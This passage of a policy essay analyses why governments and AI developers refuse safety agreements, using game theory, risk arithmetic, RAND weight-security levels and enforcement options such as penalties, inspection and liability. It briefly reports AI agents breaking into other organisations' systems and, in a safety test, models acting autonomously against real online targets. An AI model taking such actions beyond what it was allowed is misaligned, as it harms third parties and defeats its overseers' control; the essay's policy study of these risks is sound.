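A government or company that has already decided to refuse a text can easily find objections to it, because every negotiated document has flaws. Its objections are more convincing if it suggests better wording or follows the recommended practices anyway. Britain's objections are more convincing by this standard because its institute kept testing advanced models after the government declined the Paris statement. Meta's are too, because it had published a safety framework months before it rejected the Code, though a company that writes its own framework can choose terms that suit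 it.

### What China's government is trying to do

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can lead in AI without trying to build AGI, and later Chinese plans focus on using AI throughout the economy. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy. The initiative promotes AI in different industries, mainly to boost growth and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits the government to very little.

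The Chinese government's actions are consistent with its plans. A state that wanted to build AGI quickly would probably gather its scarce advanced chips into one project, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they also saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They reported that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close and thought current methods probably could not produce it.

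Some evidence suggests that China is racing to AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a one-trillion-yuan investment announcement by the Bank of China and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. Both are consistent with a race to AGI, but also with a government that wants a strong industry and fears losing its secrets. Rendall and colleagues qualify their claim that China is not obviously racing with "at any rate in public".

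The companies' ambitions are also larger than their budgets. Zhipu raised about $2 billion in total from its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that more computing power will lead to AGI, and think it would need a body that can act in the physical world.

The public evidence up to spring 2026 therefore suggests that the government's main aim is adoption. The two countries still compete. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", and China could win that contest without ever building AGI. But a contest over adoption is a weaker reason to refuse safety duties than a race to AGI. A country might accept great risks to save a month if it expects a permanent advantage from reaching AGI first, but it can usually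 recover from a month's delay if it sells AI systems every year.

Katzke and Futerman (2025) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that the dominant view in American politics is that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China. They say this does not require a race to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could compete hard in chips and commercial products while agreeing to limits on the most dangerous AI development.

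### How close Chinese models are

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that Chinese models matched Western frontier performance in 2024, naming Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3. President Trump insists that the United States is "leading China, and all others". Neither claim includes a measurement of the gap between the two countries' models in late 2026, so its present size is uncertain. A reliable figure would require running the best models from both countries on the same tests, and it would still miss any models that companies had not released.

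How much a delay matters depends on how far behind Chinese developers are. If they were six months behind, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of an American company's lead. If they were two months behind, it would use up more than two-thirds. The company's lead over its nearest American rival is often smaller than its lead over Chinese developers, and in that case it would feel most of the same pressure even if every Chinese developer closed.

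Chinese competition affects what American companies do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI set the global standard for open-source models, and that this had already led American companies, including OpenAI, to change what they release openly. These decisions affect safety because nobody can recall model weights once the public has copies. Even if critics are right that China's government isn't racing to AGI, American developers still face real pressure from Chinese companies.

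### What 272 experts think competition could do

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, suggests that many specialists take the danger of competition seriously. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the range of anonymous responses and the reasons behind them. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

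The panel considered 24 risks, including "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states rush AI systems out to gain an advantage and become more likely to release unsafe ones. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

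They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and in "pragmatic mitigations" they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

| Risk | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
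| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | about 7% |

The experts' ratings put competitive dynamics in a tie for the highest average severity. Their estimate of its chance of causing catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points with mitigations, one of the largest drops. They may have thought that competition is easier to manage than most other risks. But Saeri and colleagues warn that a high initial estimate has more room to fall, and each expert had to imagine what the mitigations would be.

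The ratings are opinions, and they may be too high. Experts rated only the risks they said they understood, so people who study AI races probably supplied many of the ratings for competitive dynamics. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, where the race story is most popular. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices.

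The survey panel also judged how harmful competition could be, which is a different question from whether competition explains any particular refusal. The panel did not treat competition as an excuse, and rated developers of general-purpose models as highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly all of the 24 risks. Saeri and colleagues add that competitive pressure tempts developers to lobby governments for weaker regulation. A developer could therefore be under real pressure and also be lobbying in its own interest.

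### Four tests of motive

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what refusers will do.

| Question | If competition constrains them | If race talk is a cover | If they object to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do they refuse when their lead narrows? | Yes | They refuse when someone proposes a rule | They refuse when a draft is bad |
| Do they behave better with a comfortable lead? | Yes | No | It makes little difference |
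| Do they accept the same duties if rivals must too? | Yes | No | Only if the wording changes |
| Do they lobby against rules that bind everyone? | No, they should want them | Yes | They oppose bad rules and offer better ones |

The last two questions are the most useful, because a company that refuses to be careful alone should welcome a law that requires its competitors to be careful too. It could still object that a national law doesn't bind foreign rivals. That objection is reasonable for rules on how developers train models within the country, but much weaker for rules that cover everyone who sells in the same market.

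The industry's lobbying gives some reason to doubt that the race is its real motive. California's SB 1047, proposed in 2024, would have required developers to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the same firm and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It raised more than $100 million to support candidates "aligned with the pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that it said would help China.

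### OpenAI and Meta

In its 2025 comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. A company that thought competition was forcing it to take risks could have used the same document to ask for safety rules that bound everyone. By November 2026 OpenAI was asking for common standards, and it cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause. A company constrained by competition should make this request, but OpenAI made it after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, when new rules were more likely anyway and a company might prefer to help write them.

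The timing of OpenAI's competitor clause is ambiguous too. The company added it three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, as one would expect if a narrowing lead was the cause. But the clause applies when a rival releases something dangerous, not when a rival catches up. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how large it thought its lead was at each point, so we can't properly answer the question about comfortable leads. Brockman's part in the super PAC doesn't establish OpenAI's motives either, because the company may not share the fund's positions.

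Meta fits the constraint explanation less well. It refused to sign the Code even though the EU's AI Act also binds its competitors in Europe, and most of its American rivals went on to sign. Kaplan's objections were legal, and taken alone, the refusal could well have been a disagreement on the merits.

Meta's record elsewhere makes this reading less likely. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2025 the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive warned that uncoordinated state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. Meta has also set up two super PACs, one to influence AI policy in California. Opposing binding rules in several places over several years suggests that a company dislikes regulation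 in general, even if its objections to one text are good.

Differing state laws are a real burden, and one national law would address that problem. Meta's position on a binding federal bill such as the FRONTIER Act would show how much of its opposition is due to those differences.

### The United States and China

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks then said the model showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to rescind the order. R1 can hardly have caused a decision made on the day it appeared, so Sacks had found a new argument for something the administration had already done.

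The records of the Biden and Trump administrations also count against the idea that belief in an AGI race leads to refusal. Biden's officials worried more about China reaching AGI first. According to Transformer, they told Axios reporters that every move they made aimed to stop China from beating the United States. Yet they made developers report safety tests and endorsed the main international declarations of their time. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and his government has refused more safety commitments. One reason may be that people who expect AGI soon also tend to expect it to be dangerous. The administrations' general attitudes to regulation explain the difference better than their views on China do.

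Trump's government doesn't consistently behave as if it were in a decisive race, either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened chip controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It also says the United States is ahead, which should have made it more willing to accept limits if a comfortable lead makes governments more careful. Its willingness to discuss incidents and human control directly with Xi is the best evidence for the constraint explanation, because those talks would commit its main rival as well. Its hostility to international bodies is at least partly an objection on the merits, since it would apply even if China joined them.

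China has promoted international AI rules even though it has fewer advanced chips and less money for AI than the United States, and limits on AI could preserve the American lead. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang announced a governance plan that called for global solidarity in keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable. China gives up little by making such proposals if it isn't racing to AGI, and they could give it more influence over rules that would also bind American companies.

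China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI even though the United States endorsed it. That counts against the constraint explanation, at least for this document.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that China is absent from the international network of AI safety institutes because its members decided not to include Chinese institutions, although China launched its own counterpart in February 2025 and proposed international cooperation on AI risks.

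## How much harm can one holdout do?

One holdout can ruin an agreement or barely affect it, depending on how the risks from different developers combine. If everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer, a single refusal can undo the precautions all the others take. If each developer adds its own risk to a total, the others can still remove most of the danger. A careful developer in the lead may also be able to build defences that protect people from the holdout.

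### Three ways that care combines

Economists study this as a problem of public goods, which benefit a whole community whoever provides them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had traditionally assumed a community gets the sum of what its members contribute, although other rules matter in practice. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only the smallest contribution. If the residents of a low-lying island each build a stretch of dike, the island's protection depends on the weakest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, the community gets the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and only one needs to find it.

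AI risks can follow any of these rules. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the capable model with the weakest safeguards, so misuse tends to follow the weakest-link rule. Accident risk adds up across companies, because each company's systems can go wrong separately.

Defence can follow the best-shot rule, because once someone has fixed a flaw in a program, no attacker can use it, whichever AI model the attacker has. Anthropic found before release that its Mythos 5 model was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. It held the model back and launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, according to a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). But defenders may not keep up. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) judged that AI was still helping attackers more than defenders.

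The rule also affects whether a developer wants to join an agreement. Suppose two developers each choose whether to be careful. Being careful lowers a developer's own payoff by 2, and full protection adds 3 to the payoff of each. Under the sum rule, each careful developer supplies half of the protection. The table shows one developer's payoff, leaving out any profit from being faster.

| Rule | Both careful | Only this developer careful | Only its rival careful | Neither careful |
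|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Best shot | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The weakest-link rule produces an assurance game, because each developer wants to be careful if the other is. The sum rule produces a prisoner's dilemma. Under the best-shot rule, each developer would rather leave the work to its rival, but would do it alone if necessary.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, also concluded that free-riding should be least common under the weakest-link rule and most common under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly supported this. A holdout therefore has the least reason to free-ride under the weakest-link rule, where it does the most damage. It may still refuse if it doubts the danger or expects to profit from speed.

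### Five developers and one holdout

Suppose five developers each have some chance of causing a disaster, and that their risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅),

where p₁ is the first developer's risk, and so on. When the risks are small, the result is close to their sum. The percentages in the table are invented.

| Risk at four developers | Risk at the fifth | Chance of at least one disaster |
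|---|---|---|
| 1% each | 1% | 4.9% |
| 1% each | 10% | 13.5% |
| 0.5% each | 10% | 11.8% |
| None | 10% | 10.0% |
| 1% each | 5% | 8.7% |
| 10% each | 10% | 41.0% |

If the fifth developer keeps its risk at 10%, the others can do little to make up for it. Halving their own risks lowers the total only from 13.5% to 11.8%. The total would fall more if the holdout halved its risk than if the other four eliminated theirs.

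The holdout looks decisive here only because the other four are already careful. If each of the five would run a 10% risk without an agreement, the chance of disaster would be 41.0%. An agreement among four of them would lower it to 13.5%, about three-quarters of the reduction they would get if all five joined.

The signers' restraint could also make the holdout more dangerous, perhaps by sending it customers whom it then rushes to serve. If the four signers each cut their risk from 10% to 1%, the holdout's risk would have to rise from 10% to about 38% to cancel the benefit. But if they cut it from 1% to 0.5%, a rise to just 11.8% would be enough. Basic precautions are therefore likely to be worthwhile even if the holdout doesn't take them, while very strict ones might not be.

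Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause pledge, that the least careful developers would set the pace, fits the weakest-link rule better than the sum rule. Under the sum rule, if five developers each posed a 10% risk and one stopped, the total risk would fall from 41.0% to 34.4%. The benefit would be smaller if that company's safety research suffered.

Careful developers still have risks of their own to reduce. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's data contractors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. About 50,000 people took part in some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

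### Shared flaws and distant laggards

Real risks may not be independent. Developers use similar training methods, so one undiscovered flaw could make several models fail. If anything that would cause a disaster at a careful developer would also cause one at the holdout, the total risk would be 10%. As under the weakest-link rule, the careful developers could not lower it by making their own models safer. If no two disasters could happen together, the total would be the sum of the individual risks, 14%.

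In this example, correlation doesn't change the total risk much, but it does change who can reduce it. It also makes shared research more valuable, because a fix for a common flaw could lower the risk at all five companies, as long as the holdout used it.

A holdout that is far behind is less dangerous, because its models can't yet do the things that worry people. If its risk were 0.1% instead of 10%, the total risk would be 4.0%, which is lower than with five careful developers at the frontier. An agreement among the leaders would then cover almost all of the danger.

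That situation won't last if the holdout keeps improving. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer with an eighth of the leaders' computing power could match their current models in two years, if it learned the better methods. The leaders could use those two years to fix vulnerable software and prepare other defences.

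### When someone steals a model

Poor security deserves separate treatment because a developer that fails to protect its model weights can let someone who has made no safety commitments obtain the model. Skipping safety tests, by contrast, creates a risk that the developer itself will cause a disaster.

Someone who steals a model avoids most of its cost. RAND, an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Thiergart (2025) points out in *Security* that a thief can also remove the developer's safety training.

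*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a British test from July 2026 that gives some idea of what a model might do without safeguards. The AI Security Institute switched off the normal protections on Mythos 5 and other models and gave them internet access. In 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, the models took autonomous action against real targets online. Because this was a hacking challenge, the result doesn't show how often the models would do this in ordinary use.

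Even if all five developers are careful, a thief could copy one of their models. If the thief's use of it has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk rises from 4.9% to 14.4%. That is worse than having one of the five hold out, because the thief adds a sixth source of risk.

Theft could also make the other developers less careful. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a theft that halved the lead would raise the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%. Anthropic's promise to delay highly capable models when it has a clear lead would no longer apply if a theft removed that lead. The victim's competitors would also be under pressure, since the thief might overtake them.

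Rivals can steal research methods as well as model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that stolen methods could save them years of work. Methods are harder to protect than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A rival can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek, among other Chinese companies, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

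Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive by comparison as distillation gets harder and customer checks get stricter. Developers that restrict public access to a model may therefore need to protect its weights better.

### Which attackers the companies can stop

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

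| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers making completely untargeted attacks |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

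In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet possible and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. The 32 experts it interviewed disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are rough benchmarks, so two reviewers could place the same company differently.

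The best current evidence concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security assessments placed both at or just below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the information came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect their models, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

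Anthropic has admitted much of this. It said in its August report that its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or states using new methods of attack, and that no frontier developer meets that standard. It had widened the exclusion for insiders in 2025. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, OpenAI told the Financial Times that security was a priority and that it had several layers of protection.

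Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards level 5, estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. If she and the Financial Times are both right, OpenAI and Anthropic advanced about one level at most in a year and a half, while their models became much more valuable to thieves. Less is known about Google, Meta and xAI, and most signers of the 2023 White House commitments could show nothing about how they protected their weights.

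Better security also slows a company down. Rosen told the Financial Times that level 4 or 5 would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. She added that this would make it harder to improve models and stay competitive, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

Every developer has a commercial reason to guard an expensive model, and that may be enough to get the developer to about level 3. Above that level, costs rise and more of the benefit goes to the public and to competitors. This gives developers a classic reason to free-ride, and it supports the view of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, that companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

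### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their model weights. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most known frontier Chinese models as completely open and unprotected. RAND notes that securing any particular copy of a model is pointless once the model is public. The developer can promise to protect its next model, but it can't recall the published one or restore safeguards that others have removed. Any commitment to check for dangerous capabilities therefore has to take effect before release.

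Open models have benefits. Customers of a hosted model must trust the provider not to misuse the data they send it. ekr considers models that run on a customer's own computer somewhat safer, although one from an untrusted developer could still behave maliciously. If careful developers stopped publishing weights, people who wanted a local model would have to get it from someone else. ekr therefore thinks it critical that trusted developers offer open models as well as hosted ones. Outside researchers can also study open models more closely.

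RAND leaves the choice to a case-by-case judgement of whether a model's risks justify controlling access. A developer can publish a model that can't do anything very dangerous without weakening anyone's safety commitments, but publishing one that could help make a biological weapon would weaken every other developer's safeguards against the same misuse.

The harm from an open release also depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The gap varies by task, and current estimates are uncertain. DeepSeek published its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed the comparable o1, but that case is now old. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states as an opinion, without test results, that GLM 5.3, an open Chinese model, is as capable as Mythos 5.

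For safety, the most useful figure would be the time between the first closed model with a particular dangerous ability and the first open model with it. Safeguards on closed models can keep the ability from the public only during that delay, so a delay of a year would give defenders three times as long to prepare as a delay of four months. The delay also limits what a thief gains by stealing a closed model instead of waiting for an open one.

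### When to go ahead without the holdout

An agreement to prevent accidents is usually worth having even without the holdout, because each signer removes its own share of the risk. An agreement to refuse dangerous requests is worth much less if the holdout offers an equally capable model without safeguards. If the holdout is a year behind, the agreement gives the signers a year, which helps only if they use it to build defences.

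The value of a security agreement also depends on how far the holdout's model trails the signers' models. A leader gains by protecting its weights even if a holdout far behind does not, since the holdout's model is a poor substitute. But if the holdout's model is nearly as good, a thief can steal that one instead, and the signers' extra security protects little more than the difference in capability.

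A joint pause is the hardest commitment to sustain with a holdout. Signers well ahead of the holdout can pause briefly without losing their lead, but an open-ended pause would eventually let the holdout overtake them. To prevent this, they would need either to get the holdout to join or to schedule a review of the pause before their lead runs out.

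## What would keep reluctant actors in?

No world police force can make governments keep a treaty, so an agreement between them lasts only if each member is better off inside it than outside. Economists call such agreements self-enforcing. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of them and found that they can often achieve little more than having no agreement would. The models concern pollution, but AI safety has the same structure when one state's caution benefits everyone but only that state bears the burden.

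### Why the fifth state stays out

Imagine that ten identical states are each deciding whether to take precautions. A state that takes them gives up 3.5 and provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself. A state acting alone would give up 3.5 to gain 1, so it does nothing. In the usual model, which a text from the FAO (the UN's food and agriculture agency) describes, the signers do whatever is best for them as a group. Three signers would not act, because each would give up 3.5 to bring the group only 3. Four signers would act, because each would bring the group 4.

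| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | All ten states together get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

With four members, no state gains by joining or leaving. If one left, the other three would stop taking precautions, and the leaver would get nothing instead of 0.5. A fifth state would get 1.5 by joining, but it already gets 4 by staying out. The coalition therefore stays at four, and the ten states together gain 26, which is 60% less than the possible 65.

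A larger coalition can be stable, but mainly when there is little to gain. If taking part cost 8.5, nine states would join and the ten together would get 13.5 out of a possible 15. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) describes a consensus that stable coalitions are small, except possibly when the benefits of cooperation are small. The paper adds that this consensus rests on particular mathematical examples, so four members out of ten should not be treated as a general rule.

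### Penalties, payments and milder texts

A state that joins gives up 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own care, so it loses 2.5. A penalty of 2.5 on outsiders exactly offsets that loss, and any higher penalty makes joining the better choice however many others have joined. An AI race would raise the penalty needed. If staying out also won a state business or influence worth 2, the penalty would have to be 4.5.

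In 2015, the economist William Nordhaus proposed using penalties this way. Members of his "climate club" would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. In his simulations, coalitions without sanctions achieved very little, while small tariffs could hold together a large coalition that cut emissions substantially. A club with a higher carbon price needed a higher tariff.

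The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, is the closest real example. Its members restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and by 2009 every UN member state had joined. The trade rules weren't the only reason, because substitutes for the chemicals also became affordable and a fund helped poorer countries switch.

Penalties are usually weaker when the club is small. Suppose that each member's trade restrictions cost an outsider 0.4. Four members could impose a penalty of 1.6, and a fifth state would still stay out. Seven members could impose a penalty of 2.8, and an eighth state would gain by joining. A club may therefore fail with four members but succeed with eight under the same rules.

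Members could also pay outsiders to join. If a fifth state joins, each of the four existing members gains 1 and the fifth loses 2.5. The four could cover that loss by paying 0.625 each, which would leave each of them with a net gain of 0.375. But a state that expects an offer has a reason to hold out for it, and existing members may ask why nobody paid them.

The remaining option is to ask for less. Suppose a milder text costs each participant 1.2, and each participant adds a benefit of 0.5 for every state. Joining would then cost a state 0.7 on balance, so a penalty of 1 would bring in all ten states, for a total gain of 38. The same penalty would leave the demanding text with four members and a total gain of at most 26. If the club could impose a penalty above 2.5, the demanding text would again be the better choice, with a total gain of 65.

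AI declarations with weaker terms attract more supporters. The New Delhi Declaration, for example, attracted far more than the stricter Paris Call. But weakening a text doesn't guarantee that anyone keeps it. *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements* reports that governments softened the Kyoto climate targets for several participants after the United States abandoned the treaty. The paper predicted that many signatories would probably miss even the softer targets.

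### Waiting until enough others join

Under a minimum-participation clause, a treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined. In the example with trade restrictions, a threshold of eight would solve the start-up problem. If seven states had signed, the eighth would choose between a payoff of 4.5 and no treaty. The last two would then join to avoid the penalty. No state would have to take precautions under a treaty with too few members to protect it.

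A higher threshold gives each state more reason to sign but also more power to block the treaty. If the treaty needed all ten states, each would face a choice between 6.5 and nothing. But nine willing states could get 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth may not believe their threat to give up. If they do stick to the rule, one state's refusal can keep the treaty from taking effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has still not taken effect because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and several, including the United States and China, have never ratified it. An AI treaty that required both countries to ratify would give each a veto.

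Promises that depend on rivals' conduct work without a treaty. A developer can announce what it will do if others do the same, as Anthropic does in Appendix A of its policy. This suits an assurance game because the developer doesn't have to be careful alone. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad and at sea, and he invited the Soviet Union to respond. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Both sides could move quickly because neither had to sign anything.

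They also had no way to check each other's cuts, and American officials later doubted that Russia had carried out everything it promised. Conditional promises have the same weakness in AI, because a developer that can't see what its rivals do can decide that the condition has not been met.

### Proof as a condition of joining

Inspection could help keep reluctant actors in if a club made it a condition of membership. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted outside evaluators placed inside AI companies and described them as the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They would have much the same access as employees, report incidents, and assess training methods as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

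Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but haven't shown them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. An evaluator with that much to lose might hesitate to publish bad news. A club could reduce this problem by collecting fees from all its members and choosing the evaluators itself.

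States would find inspection harder to accept, and AI development is difficult to check from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares checking it with checking compliance with two arms control agreements. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but left out underground ones, which they could not. Later, American and Soviet negotiators set limits on missiles, which satellites could count. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one running an existing model.

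The test ban shows that negotiators may have to limit what they can check, such as the number of chips in a building, even if the danger lies elsewhere. It also shows that an incomplete agreement can still be worthwhile, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere even though France and China stayed out and kept testing there for years. But the three countries continued to test underground, and an AI agreement that covered only large training runs could similarly push developers towards methods that need less computing power.

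### Access to markets and chips

A large market can hold reluctant companies to its rules by making compliance a condition of selling there. The EU's AI Act applies to developers that sell in the EU, so Meta must comply with it even though it refused to sign the Code of Practice. This is the strongest evidence that market access can bind a company that doesn't want to make commitments.

A company can still give up all or part of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a new family of models that process images as well as text, complaining that the regulatory environment was unpredictable. The threat of exclusion also has little effect on a developer that earns nothing in the market or publishes its model weights.

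Chips could provide more leverage than customers, because developers in every country need them to train frontier models and few companies can make the most advanced ones. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near monopoly on advanced chips, and that the Dutch company ASML has a near-total monopoly on a machine needed to make them. The governments of these companies and of their main customers could allow chip sales only to buyers that accept safety inspections.

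American export controls currently restrict China's access to chips whether or not Chinese developers test their models, so a Chinese developer gains no chips by becoming more careful. In the worked example, by contrast, the penalty works only because it stops when a state joins. A permanent ban may slow a rival down, which is its main purpose, but it gives the rival no incentive to sign anything.

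Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The New Indian Express sees a tension between these aims. It cites the two-country model from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, in which a leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. According to the newspaper, this situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when its chip supply is cut. A shortage also gives China another reason to build its own chip industry, and the leverage from export controls would shrink as that industry grew.

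### Making developers pay for harm

Liability gives a developer that never signs a pledge a reason to be careful, because people it harms can sue. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* proposes relying on existing American liability law for a few years, together with a duty to publish safety practices. Courts can apply general principles to harms that lawmakers did not foresee, and nobody has to decide in advance how every developer should test its models.

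Liability is weakest for the worst disasters because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has no financial reason to pay more than that to remove the danger. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, though no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Victims would also have to show which model caused the harm and pursue a developer that might be abroad.

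Amodei wants both regulation and liability. He argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that a company should remain responsible for careless harm even if it has followed every AI law. Companies would then still have a reason to take precautions that lawmakers had not thought of.

### One law for every competitor

If the main obstacle is fear of a careless rival, a law that binds the rival removes much of that fear. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept review by independent organisations. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that companies that only use other developers' AI would have the lightest duties. Representative Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the wider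 package, hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January will have to start again.

Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei's November outline for a law includes audits that could block an unsafe model and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build its successor. Anthropic's own experimental wait is 14 days. The difference is consistent with a company being willing to accept a longer delay if its competitors must accept it too.

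A single national law can also lower standards. The package that Obernolte drafted would override state laws on how companies build AI. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The federal law would bind every developer, but its duties could be weaker than those in California, New York or Illinois. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to demand more in most areas.

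A law may also slow developers down where the danger doesn't justify it. Han and colleagues examined this in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022). In the short races they studied, taking safety precautions benefits the teams as a group only when the risk of setbacks exceeds a certain level. Punishing every unsafe team can help above that level but does harm below it.

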